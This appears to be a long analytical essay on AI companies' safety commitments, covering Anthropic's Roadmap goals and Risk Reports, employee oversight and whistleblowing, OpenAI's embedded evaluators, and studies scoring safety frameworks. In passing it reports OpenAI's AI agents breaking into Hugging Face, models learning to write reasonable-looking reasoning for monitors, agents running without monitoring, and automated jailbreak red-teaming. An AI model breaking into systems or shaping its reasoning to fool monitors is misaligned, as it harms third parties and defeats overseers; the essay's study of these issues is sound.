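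Outsiders could also have been misled. A customer who heard in June 2025 that Anthropic had reached its ASL-3 security standard would have had to read the footnote to learn that the standard made an exception for the company's own skilled staff.

Karnofsky also worries that the focus on weights may have drawn attention away from duller work. Anthropic had many small weaknesses that had little to do with weights in particular, and a prominent goal about weights gave people little reason to fix them. The Roadmap goal "Leveling up across the board" is partly an attempt to correct this.

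### Goals that nobody could reach

People at Anthropic generally understood the vaguer ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protection against theft by state-backed programmes. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

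The urgency of the ASL-3 work disappeared. Staff could pursue long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirements would not apply soon.

The unreachable goals also put pressure on the company's assessments of its own models. Karnofsky expected that declaring a threshold crossed, and then having to slow down or stop alone, would badly damage Anthropic and do the public little good. He says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track.

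He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. His testimony can't settle this, though, because people are poor judges of whether pressure has affected their own conclusions. Anthropic was already calling some of these assessments more subjective than it liked, and a slight bias in a subjective assessment is hard for anyone to detect.

Karnofsky expected risk reports to be more honest under the new policy, because no conclusion in them would automatically force the company to pause. The results so far are mixed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk from AI that automates research and development as "very low". METR, which had access to some non-public material, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this rating. Anthropic planned to revise the text,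 and METR (2026) published a second review that anticipated the changes but advised readers to rely on the original review.

In August, however, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting on aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Karnofsky hoped the new policy would make this kind of admission easier, but after those incidents Anthropic would have had trouble defending an unchanged rating under any policy.

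### Ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial

Karnofsky concludes that a public goal works best as a forcing function when it is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. A goal is robustly beneficial if the company should still be glad to have reached it even if circumstances change or another use of its time comes to look better. As an analogy, he expects to run a 5K faster if he tries to beat his own record than if he tries to beat the world record.

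The rule fits his three examples, but he already knew how they had turned out. Resistance to jailbreaks counts as achievable because Anthropic achieved it, and he admits that this was not obvious beforehand. A company choosing new goals doesn't know how they will turn out, and it could easily excuse goals it would have met anyway by calling them "achievable". Experiments on goal difficulty are a better test of the idea than three cases from one company.

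For the Roadmap, Anthropic's staff asked who would need to be involved in each goal and whether those people thought it could be done. They also tried to imagine situations where they would regret promising it. Some employees doubted that the Roadmap would be as powerful as the old commitments. Karnofsky was fairly optimistic because he expected missing a goal to embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and affect performance reviews, but he called it an open question. Any company can use performance reviews as a private penalty without publishing anything.

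He also noticed that reports can influence later decisions. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it published a report on its safeguards, including the filters, access controls, rewards for people who found jailbreaks, and procedures for responding to new ones. The writers had to gather information from all over the company, which taught them where the protections were weakest. Later, when someone proposed changing how the filters worked or exempting another customer, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update to the report. They could still make the change, but they needed a reason they were willing to publish.

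This is one of the more believable parts of Karnofsky's account, because he is reporting a remark he heard many times. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, makes a related point about writing in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. His colleagues had written practice safety cases for imaginary future models, but writing about real models exposed constraints that the exercises had not. For example, they had to work out exactly what security systems the company had.

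### What happened to the Roadmap goals

Anthropic logs changes on its Roadmap page and keeps the old wording of completed, changed or retired goals in an archive, *Previous goals*. The two pages show twelve goals since February 2026, counting the two security projects that Anthropic began in the spring as separate goals.

| Goal and month set | Original date | Changed date | Outcome | Anthropic's stated reason or comment |
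|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects (February) | 1 April 2026 | None | Met, logged on 2 April | It had chosen and begun two projects |
| Internal report on data retention (February) | 1 April 2026 | None | Met on 29 March, with no successor goal | Other internal processes would provide enough pressure |
| A roadmap for policymakers (February) | 1 July 2026 | None | Met, logged on 8 July | Its Advanced AI Framework fulfilled the goal |
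| Upholding Claude's Constitution (February) | 1 October 2026 | None, but reworded in July | Retired on 19 October, partly achieved | It wanted to reflect on which alignment goals are most effective |
| World-class internal red-teaming (February) | 1 January 2027 | None | Met on 6 October | Its system matched or beat the best human entry in 24 of 24 comparisons |
| Secure research environment, phase 1 (April) | 15 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 | Broadly met, without the physical security controls | It moved the date to put resources into "Leveling up across the board" |
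| Prototype of provable inference (April) | 30 September 2026 | None | Met | The prototype runs on its production systems |
| Fully automated attack investigations (February) | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | None given |
| "Eyes on everything" (February) | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | None given |
| Leveling up across the board (February) | 1 July 2027 | None | Open, widened on 19 October | Its growing data centres made two more areas of security important |
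| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators (October) | 15 December 2026 | None | Open | It had recently committed to embedding evaluators itself |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development (October) | 15 January 2027 | None | Open | The speed of AI development could itself become a major risk |

Anthropic says it has met six of its twelve goals, one of them after moving the date by four and a half months. It has retired one, and five remain open. Anthropic chose the goals and judges whether it has met them. Nobody has compared it with a similar company that had no Roadmap, so nobody can say how much of this work it would have done without one.

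The six successes are also a weak test of whether public goals help departments work together. A fairly small group could achieve most of them by choosing projects, writing a document or building a prototype. The prototype for provable inference, which checks that an output came from a particular set of weights, is a partial exception. While developing it, Anthropic began signing all its internal model traffic, which must have affected quite a few teams. But the goals that most obviously need the whole company, "Eyes on everything" and "Leveling up across the board", are still open.

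Anthropic will be able to interpret the second of those goals generously. It promised a "strong majority" of the improvements on a list, without giving a percentage, and in October it added improvements in data-centre and platform security to the list. The additions seem sensible, since an old list would leave out new risks, but an outsider who compares the final result with the original goal will be comparing two different lists.

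### The goal Anthropic met early

The red-teaming goal has the clearest measure of success. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, in this case jailbreaks. Anthropic pays members of the public to find them through a bug bounty, and it wanted an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all those people together. In February it was only moderately confident that it could build one by 1 January 2027.

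Anthropic tested its automated system on bounties the company ran between 20 April and 11 September 2026. The bounties involved eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of filters, for a total of 24 combinations. For each combination, Anthropic compared the system with the best human entry. The system won 23 times and tied once. It took one or two days, while the bounties took weeks or months.

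This is a strong result, and the best human entry is a demanding standard. However, the February goal covered chemical as well as biological weapons, and Anthropic reported results only for its biological filters. It also said a more detailed account would follow, so outsiders could not yet check how it had judged a win.

The goal was meant to keep Anthropic ahead of attackers as capable as state-sponsored teams, and a test against the UK's AI Security Institute would have been more informative about such attackers than the public test against bounty hunters. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, observed that the institute seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. That was before Anthropic finished its system, which may now do better than the institute too.

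### Dates moved and goals dropped

The secure research environment is a small prototype of how Anthropic might work under extreme security, including networks isolated from the outside world. Ten days before the first phase was due, the company moved the date from 15 May to 30 September. It said it would improve safety more by accelerating its general security work. This may well be true, and a safety goal shouldn't keep people from more useful safety work. But any company that falls behind can give the same explanation, and outsiders can't compare the progress gained on one project with the progress lost on the other.

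The change also caused a small communication failure on a page meant to give everyone the same deadline. From 5 May, the heading for the security projects gave 15 September as one of the two target dates, although the log on the same page gave 30 September for both. Anthropic corrected the mistake twelve weeks later, on 29 July.

In May Anthropic also wrote that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible in the next one or two years. By October it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments "in the near future". The October plan is narrower, as it covers systems that run models and not all of the company's research. Still, anyone who used the May update to predict the direction of the work would probably have been wrong.

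The data retention goal ended differently. Some customers pay for an arrangement in which Anthropic keeps no record of their conversations, which makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic finished its internal report on the problem three days early and promised that by 11 May it would either set a new public goal or announce that it would not. On 5 May it announced that it would not, since it had begun a major project to improve data retention for some future models and thought a public deadline would not help. This may not have hurt staff, if the internal deadlines were as good as Anthropic believed, but outsiders could no longer tell when to expect the improvement.

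The retired goal concerned Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to think and behave. Anthropic promised to keep the public version current, to check training data against the document, and to assess its models' behaviour partly by examining their internal workings. It also promised to test those assessments thoroughly, probably by trying them on models deliberately trained to misbehave.

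In July Anthropic reworded the first of these promises and called the change a clarification. The deadline for updating the public Constitution was originally 90 days after relevant internal updates, and is now 90 days after Anthropic deploys a model trained on the new version. Training takes time, so the 90 days will usually start later.

When the goal came due in October, Anthropic reported that it had kept the Constitution up to date and made the examination of models' internal workings an important part of its assessments. It had tested the assessments less than it intended. In February it had expressed high confidence in the parts of the goal that did not depend on examining models' internal workings and only moderate confidence in the rest, so it seems to have fallen short in one of the areas where it had expected to succeed. It had also stopped routinely checking the training data,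 because the check had found nothing that other reviews missed.

Anthropic explained why it ended that check but said much less about why it retired the whole goal. It said it wanted to think about which goals are most effective for alignment and would publish more later. The Roadmap has had no dated alignment goal since then. For readers who want to know where Anthropic's alignment work is heading, the lack of such a goal matters more than the shortfall in testing, which Anthropic at least reported plainly.

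### After 19 October

As of 24 November 2026, Anthropic had logged no changes to the Roadmap since 19 October. It updated its policy page on 2 December but still listed version 3.4, from July, as the current policy.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would place evaluators inside AI companies and make developers wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next. These ideas partly overlap with both open policy goals, so Anthropic seems to be working on the goals. But the essay is about principles and may not amount to the detailed proposals Anthropic promised, which are supposed to explain, for instance, who would pay the evaluators.

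On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Amodei said the delay could be longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its general commitment to pause, so the delay supports Karnofsky's argument that a company can slow down without a rule that forces it to. The delay also shows a limit of the Roadmap as a guide for outsiders, who could have read every goal on the public page without learning that a delay was likely.

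The next few weeks will be more informative, because four of the five open goals are due between 15 December and 15 January. Anthropic thinks it plausible that AI could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and has said it expects to have accomplished most of its Roadmap goals by then.

### What the Risk Reports admit

None of the most serious failures that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 was a missed Roadmap goal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, described several mistakes in how the company trained, tested and protected its models. The largest involved outside contractors who talk with Claude to provide feedback for training. Anthropic's systems had labelled these conversations as internal use, so they did not apply the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people exchanged 133 million messages with the models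 over eleven months before Anthropic corrected the problem.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that this increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to a more worrying admission that the discovery made Anthropic think it more likely to have other problems of the same kind. The gap was still open when the company published its February report, which had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

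Practice clearly did not match the text here. Since February the Roadmap had stated that ASL-3 protections safeguarded the company's most powerful models, and the filters are a central part of those protections. Everyone at Anthropic could read this, but presumably the people responsible for the contractors' platforms either didn't connect it with a label on their traffic or assumed that somebody else had. It was also the sort of unglamorous problem that Karnofsky feared the company was neglecting.

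In another incident involving contractors, in April 2026, an outsider alerted Anthropic that a few of them had found a way to use Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without restrictions. The company reviewed records of their conversations and judged the risk to be low.

Some of the mistakes occurred in training. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards or punishes what a model writes there, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful as a warning. Anthropic tries to keep the reasoning out of the scoring, but it estimated that some had been included in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. It had previously believed it had removed almost all such errors. Mowshowitz argues that people should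 still doubt that the problem is fixed, since the company keeps finding new cases.

In another case, Anthropic wanted to train a model to report its own bad behaviour, but a bug meant the training also taught the model to behave badly. The company noticed and restarted the training from an earlier point. Its routine check of training data against the Constitution might not have caught this, because the examples could have looked reasonable even though the model was learning to imitate the wrong parts of them. That makes it harder to interpret the fact that the check found nothing new.

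The report also disclosed that AI agents with access to sensitive resources had at one point run without monitoring or restrictions. The "Eyes on everything" goal is meant to prevent this, and the incident suggests it addresses a real weakness.

The old rules would have made it clearer whether any of these failures broke the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic may now deviate from the policy if it reports the deviation, so it arguably complied by disclosing the contractor gap. This gives the company a reason to report its failures, though it may sound like a loophole. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of Risk Reports, but changed his mind because Anthropic had revealed alarming things that it could have kept to itself.

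Mowshowitz's more favourable view depends on Anthropic not having left out anything worse. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and such a review might find omissions of this kind. The trust had not requested one when he wrote about the August report.

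## What employees can see that the public cannot

Anthropic counts on its employees to notice if a public Risk Report leaves out too much. Its policy says that a large number of them will have the unredacted report and can raise concerns. This gives outsiders some reason to trust the redacted version, since misleading cuts would go unchallenged only if many employees who had read the full text kept quiet.

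These employees may still find it easy to keep quiet. They have other work to do, many of them probably know little about biological weapons or how to test for deception, and complaining might do them more harm than it does good. Internal transparency, or giving a company's staff access to its safety goals, risk findings and decisions, makes the check possible but doesn't ensure that anyone carries it out.

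### Who gets which version

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, access depends on a person's position and on the document.

| Reader | Roadmap | Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Full text | Full text, with the feedback that staff gave on it |
| At least 200 employees | Full text | Full text |
| Other regular-clearance staff | Full text, if they work full-time | Minimally redacted |
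| Outside reviewer, when there is one | Not mentioned | Full text, apart from legally necessary cuts |
| Public | Redacted | Redacted, with each cut disclosed |

Anthropic does not promise either document to outside contractors.

Until July 2026, all regular-clearance staff were entitled to read the unredacted Risk Report. Anthropic reduced the guaranteed readership to at least 200 people because some information might be both material to its risk assessment and too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grew. This concern is reasonable, since each extra reader might leak the text or have an account stolen.

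But the change affects the information that most needs the check, because a public report that omits that information may count as significantly redacted. An employee with the minimally redacted copy can still notice a cut made only in the public version, but can't judge a cut made in both.

The minimum also stays at 200 employees however large the company gets, which would be one in five at a company of 1,000 and one in 25 at a company of 5,000. The policy has no rule for choosing them, which matters because they could be mostly the managers who approved the report or mostly engineers from departments that had nothing to do with it.

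The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let employees request a summary of test results and of the recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's leaders on severe risks. An employee has to think to ask, and may not want others to know they asked. A summary is also a poor check on a public document because it may leave out the same details.

### How much can 200 readers catch?

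Suppose a Risk Report contains a misleading cut, and each of the 200 readers has an independent 1% chance of noticing and reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If only five people compare the two versions, it falls to about 5%. Each of those five would need a one-in-three chance of catching the cut to bring the overall chance back to 87%. Giving a few experts time to compare the versions may therefore catch more misleading cuts than sending the report to many people.

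People who do notice may also wait for one another, a problem that game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose n people have all noticed the cut. Each of them values having it reported at b, but whoever reports it pays a cost c, which is smaller than b. One person alone would report it. If several people cannot agree on who should do it, and all follow the same strategy, the probability that nobody reports it is

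(c/b)^(n/(n − 1)).

If the trouble of complaining is a fifth of the benefit, two people will both stay silent 4% of the time, while 200 people will all stay silent about 20% of the time. With more readers, somebody is more likely to notice a bad cut, but everyone who notices also has a better excuse to leave it to someone else. Discussing the report together would help, since readers could then choose one person to complain or sign a joint complaint.

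Anthropic partly addresses the lack of time by asking staff for comprehensive feedback before it publishes a Risk Report, including on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer see this feedback before they approve the report, and the board and the trust receive it afterwards. Someone who has just spent a day looking for flaws in the full report is well placed to judge the public version.

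However, staff can't point out a problem that nobody has noticed. In February 2026 the rules still entitled all regular-clearance employees to the unredacted Risk Report, but that report did not cover the contractors' platforms, where the biological weapons filters were off. Comparing the full text with the public version would not have revealed the problem, because it was missing from both. An employee who worked on those platforms might have caught it by comparing the report with the actual systems, which takes considerably more work.

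### Where a complaint goes

An Anthropic employee who thinks a redaction is misleading can complain, but the complaint doesn't automatically trigger any action. The report counts as significantly redacted only if the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust decides that it is. Even then, the policy requires an outside review only if the report also covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. For less capable models, the employee depends on the company choosing to change the text or the trust choosing to ask for a review.

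Anthropic has a more formal process for reporting breaches of the policy itself. Staff can report anonymously or under their own names, and can choose from recipients who include at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect the person from retaliation and update the board every quarter on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. If it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

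These rules are fairly strong on paper. The quarterly updates are especially useful, because a manager who dismissed a complaint would know that the board would hear about it. But the process covers "potential noncompliance with this policy", and a misleading document may still comply. Anthropic says only that it will "aim to minimize" redactions, and it is hard to prove that a company did not try. Missing a Roadmap goal is not a breach either. An employee who believes the company weakened a goal because it was proving too hard could cite Anthropic's promise to "strive to avoid" this, but would then have to argue that the company had not tried hard enough.

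About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers could presumably find out whether 200 people received a report, but they are not supposed to assess the report's quality.

### Freedom to speak outside the company

An employee who raises a safety concern internally without success might want to warn the public. Non-disparagement agreements forbid people to criticise a company, and Anthropic promises not to use them in a way that could discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. If it offers someone an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, that person may still raise safety concerns and disclose that the clause exists.

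This protects criticism but does not guarantee permission to reveal confidential information. An employee could probably say "I have read the full report, and the public version is misleading" but not explain why. Outsiders would then have to choose between the employee's word and the company's. The statement could still be valuable if several people made it, or if it led the trust to ask for a review. The reviewer could read the full text and publish an opinion on whether the cuts were reasonable.

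OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that the company had removed clauses that required employees to stay silent and allowed it to take back stock options it had already granted, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Employees who could lose their stock options by speaking had a strong reason not to, whatever OpenAI's safety documents promised about openness.

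As passed in 2025, California's SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers or violations to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It covers those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer in a data-centre team who received an unredacted Risk Report and noticed that the public version had an unjustified redaction might not qualify. A safety researcher who does qualify would lose this protection by going to a journalist instead of an official.

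### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A recent dispute at OpenAI illustrates that a general right to raise concerns may do little to reassure people when the rules about whom they may talk to are unclear. In early October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which was investigating how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July.

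OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that the company called this a breach of trust. AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that it denied firing them for warning about the dangers of AI.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They say they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. Korbak says he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation. Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep AI models' reasoning readable. He says that he removed sensitive details before sharing material and consulted his managers, and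 that board members and top executives knew about the work. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting and says she asked for that access to be removed when she no longer needed it. The IT department failed to remove it, and she accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she reported within minutes.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, and both the three researchers and OpenAI have reputations to defend. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary co-written by people who help AI whistleblowers, notes that OpenAI repeated its accusation without giving further evidence. The commentary also reports Balesni's claim that he was told the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. If his claim is accurate, at least one dismissal was partly about the kind of contact that lets outsiders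 check what a company says about itself.

Korbak and colleagues argue that if conduct that was normal in September could get someone dismissed in October, everyone at OpenAI has to guess where the limit is. Even an employee who believes OpenAI's version may decide that talking to an evaluator isn't worth the risk. Only the three dismissed researchers have described this fear publicly, in the letter, so it is unclear how common it is among those who stayed. They want OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which is a sensible request and easy to meet. Staff need to know that rule at least as well as they need to know the company's safety goals.

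### Outside assessors who can talk to employees

Outside assessors could do some of the checking that employees lack the time or freedom to do. In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced the first arrangements, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The dismissed researchers had worried that OpenAI would use their case as an excuse to end its work with METR or to limit outsiders' access. METR kept its role, but the access is much narrower than an employee's.

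Depending on the project, Apollo's assessors may get access to OpenAI's unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, but talking to employees is harder. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI has approved particular employees to speak to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation. An employee who isn't on the approved list and has noticed something worrying in an internal report therefore can't discuss it properly with the assessors without the company finding out. Anthropic's internal reporting process at least allows anonymity.

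Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that interviews matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. An employee might mention the contractor gap at Anthropic, for example, in conversation long before anyone thought of putting it in a report.

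OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. This is a fair answer for a pilot, but OpenAI still controls which conversations take place.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes Apollo's explanation that it can publish what employees say in these discussions only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that an employee had said something OpenAI would not confirm, but they would have little basis for judging whether it was embarrassing, secret or wrong.

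Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work is an essential part of the agreement. This right is valuable because readers can give less weight to a favourable finding if they know what the assessors could not investigate.

Transluce has a six-week project, starting in early December, to study how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access is not comparable to an employee's. The listed access includes models, test records and safety case documents, but not staff interviews. Transluce can request more access and will report what OpenAI granted or declined. It may not publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff can use, but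 OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will get the full findings.

The committee will learn more than the public, as Anthropic's trust does. This is better than having no outside reader, but the public still has to rely on a small group to act on what it reads.

### What staff have said

The best-known early evidence of what staff believed is a report that the US State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI. According to *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024), Gladstone spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One employee complained that their company was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another feared that their company could not contain the highly capable AI it expected to build fairly soon. Gladstone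 also reported that many technical staff privately considered their companies' security inadequate against a sophisticated attacker.

These interviews are weak evidence about how common such views were. The figure of 200 includes people who did not work at AI companies, and only selected concerns were published, without the names of the employees or their employers. The interviews also took place before most developers had published safety frameworks. They are most useful for explaining why people stayed silent. Jeremie Harris, a co-author, told Perrigo that many of these people thought they would lose their influence over later decisions if they blew the whistle. No promise about non-disparagement can prevent that loss, which may well be greatest for a conscientious employee who is already improving things from within.

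Staff have been much more willing to speak as a group about policy. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 of the signers were from OpenAI. Signers could see that many colleagues had also signed, and the letter revealed no company secrets, so signing it was much safer than reporting that an employer's risk report was misleading. The letter is good evidence that many employees care about where AI development is heading, but not that they have read their company's safety framework.

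The most direct evidence would come from a survey of what staff know. Researchers could ask a random sample of employees at each developer to name a safety goal that affects their team, say when it is due, and explain where they would report a misleading document. They would also need to ask whether employees would expect to keep their jobs after reporting one. If the 200 people with the full Risk Report could answer these questions and most of their colleagues could not, Anthropic would have a reasonable check on its redactions but little evidence that its Roadmap was getting the whole company to work towards the same goals.

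## Studies that score the published documents

Outsiders have no unredacted copies to compare and rarely get to question employees, so they mostly have to judge an AI developer by the documents it publishes. Several groups of researchers have read these documents closely and scored them. They mostly measured how much companies had promised or disclosed, and none of them tested whether other readers understood the documents, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that readers could tell where a company's safety work was heading.

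### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025, revised 2026) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Their 65 criteria come from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria form four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them, and decides who is responsible for them.

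Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among its peers on every criterion would score 54%. Stelling and colleagues think this shows that companies could write much stronger frameworks now. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest for governance, at 20% and 75%. AI companies could copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks have long had. For risk analysis, even the combined best practices would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet invented the methods needed to meet the criteria.

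The 54% is a less certain target than it looks, because on 16 of the 65 criteria the best mark went to a company outside the five that the study treats as leading developers. NVIDIA, for example, got the best mark for emergency procedures because it promised regular safety drills. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies with less advanced models may find ambitious promises easier to publish, since they face less pressure to carry them out.

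### How one sentence gets its mark

Each criterion has seven possible marks. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the subject, then 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% for increasingly thorough treatment, and 100% if the treatment couldn't reasonably be better.

One criterion is whether a company has described the most risk it is willing to accept in each area, and describing a scenario is enough to meet it. Google DeepMind got 10% because its framework refers to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase. xAI got 50% because it specified "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages" from certain kinds of misuse but gave no limit for the risk of losing control of a model. Meta got 75% for listing the catastrophes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud.

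These marks seem fair. Readers can tell from Meta's list which outcomes the company is worried about, but have to guess from Google DeepMind's phrase. Neither the list nor the phrase shows how likely a catastrophe would have to be before the company acted. No company scored more than 10% on a separate criterion for giving probabilities.

The criterion on describing acceptable risk counts for about 2.3% of the total score. If Google DeepMind had described its limits as well as Meta did, its overall score would have risen by only one and a half percentage points, from about 20% to 22%, but that would have put it ahead of Meta, which scored 21%.

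First place was just as close, with Anthropic one point ahead of OpenAI. Anthropic got 100% for stating how often it would test its models, measured both in time and in increases in computing power, while OpenAI got 0%. Full marks on that criterion would have added 1.25 points to OpenAI's total, so one sentence about a testing schedule might have put it first.

The researchers admit that they checked whether a company had described a process but could not check whether the process was any good. Anthropic had doubled the interval between its tests in 2024 and still got full marks on this criterion for having one.

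### Why the researchers could not predict what companies would do

Stelling and colleagues gave lower marks for phrases such as "may consider" than for firm promises. They concluded that vague commitments make it difficult to predict a company's decisions, to judge whether its planned responses are adequate, or to tell afterwards whether it has kept its word. This is the study's most direct evidence on whether outsiders can see where a company is heading, and it is discouraging. The researchers reviewed more than 100 pages of frameworks and wrote over 100,000 words explaining their marks, while a customer or legislator will probably spend at most an hour on the same documents.

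Some promises are hard to interpret even when clearly worded, because they depend on other companies. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so an outsider who wants to know whether Meta would stop development also has to know what its competitors' models can do.

Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks during the study and lost marks for it. In February 2025 xAI promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some circumstances, but by August it said only that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that might review its decisions, but its revised framework referred only to an "appropriate governance function". Neither company explained these changes, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had learned something, changed only what it disclosed, or lowered its standards. Anthropic, by contrast, published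 a long explanation when it dropped its commitment to pause.

The researchers suggest that the frameworks currently serve internal iteration better than outside accountability, because flexible wording suits a company whose staff are still working out which tests and safeguards work, but gives regulators and the public little to hold the company to. The marks support the claim about accountability well. The claim about internal use is more of a guess, because the study has no evidence from inside the companies. The disagreement inside Anthropic over its security standard suggests that wording too vague for outsiders may also be too vague for staff.

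### Promises to the White House

Scoring the text of a framework cannot show whether the company followed it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence of what companies had done. Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and marking AI-generated images.

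The researchers turned the government's wording into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched each of the 16 companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024 for evidence that the company had done what each indicator described. The average score in their study, published in August 2025, was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

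Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9%, but this does not fit its other figures. This commitment had three indicators, and no company satisfied all of them. Even if the other five companies had each satisfied two, the average would have been only 20.8%.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public statement good enough to earn the point. The company may have broken its promise, or it may protect its weights well but not disclose how, to avoid helping thieves. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly. Some signatories also develop few models of their own and so have few weights to protect.

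A point also does not prove that a company kept its promise. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, but eight of them made no models that produced either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers knew about the encryption but gave the point because the commitment was so vague that almost any constructive step would satisfy it.

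They recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. Companies might also publish a report after six months on what they have done. Anthropic's self-graded log of its Roadmap goals partly does this.

### Two broader indexes

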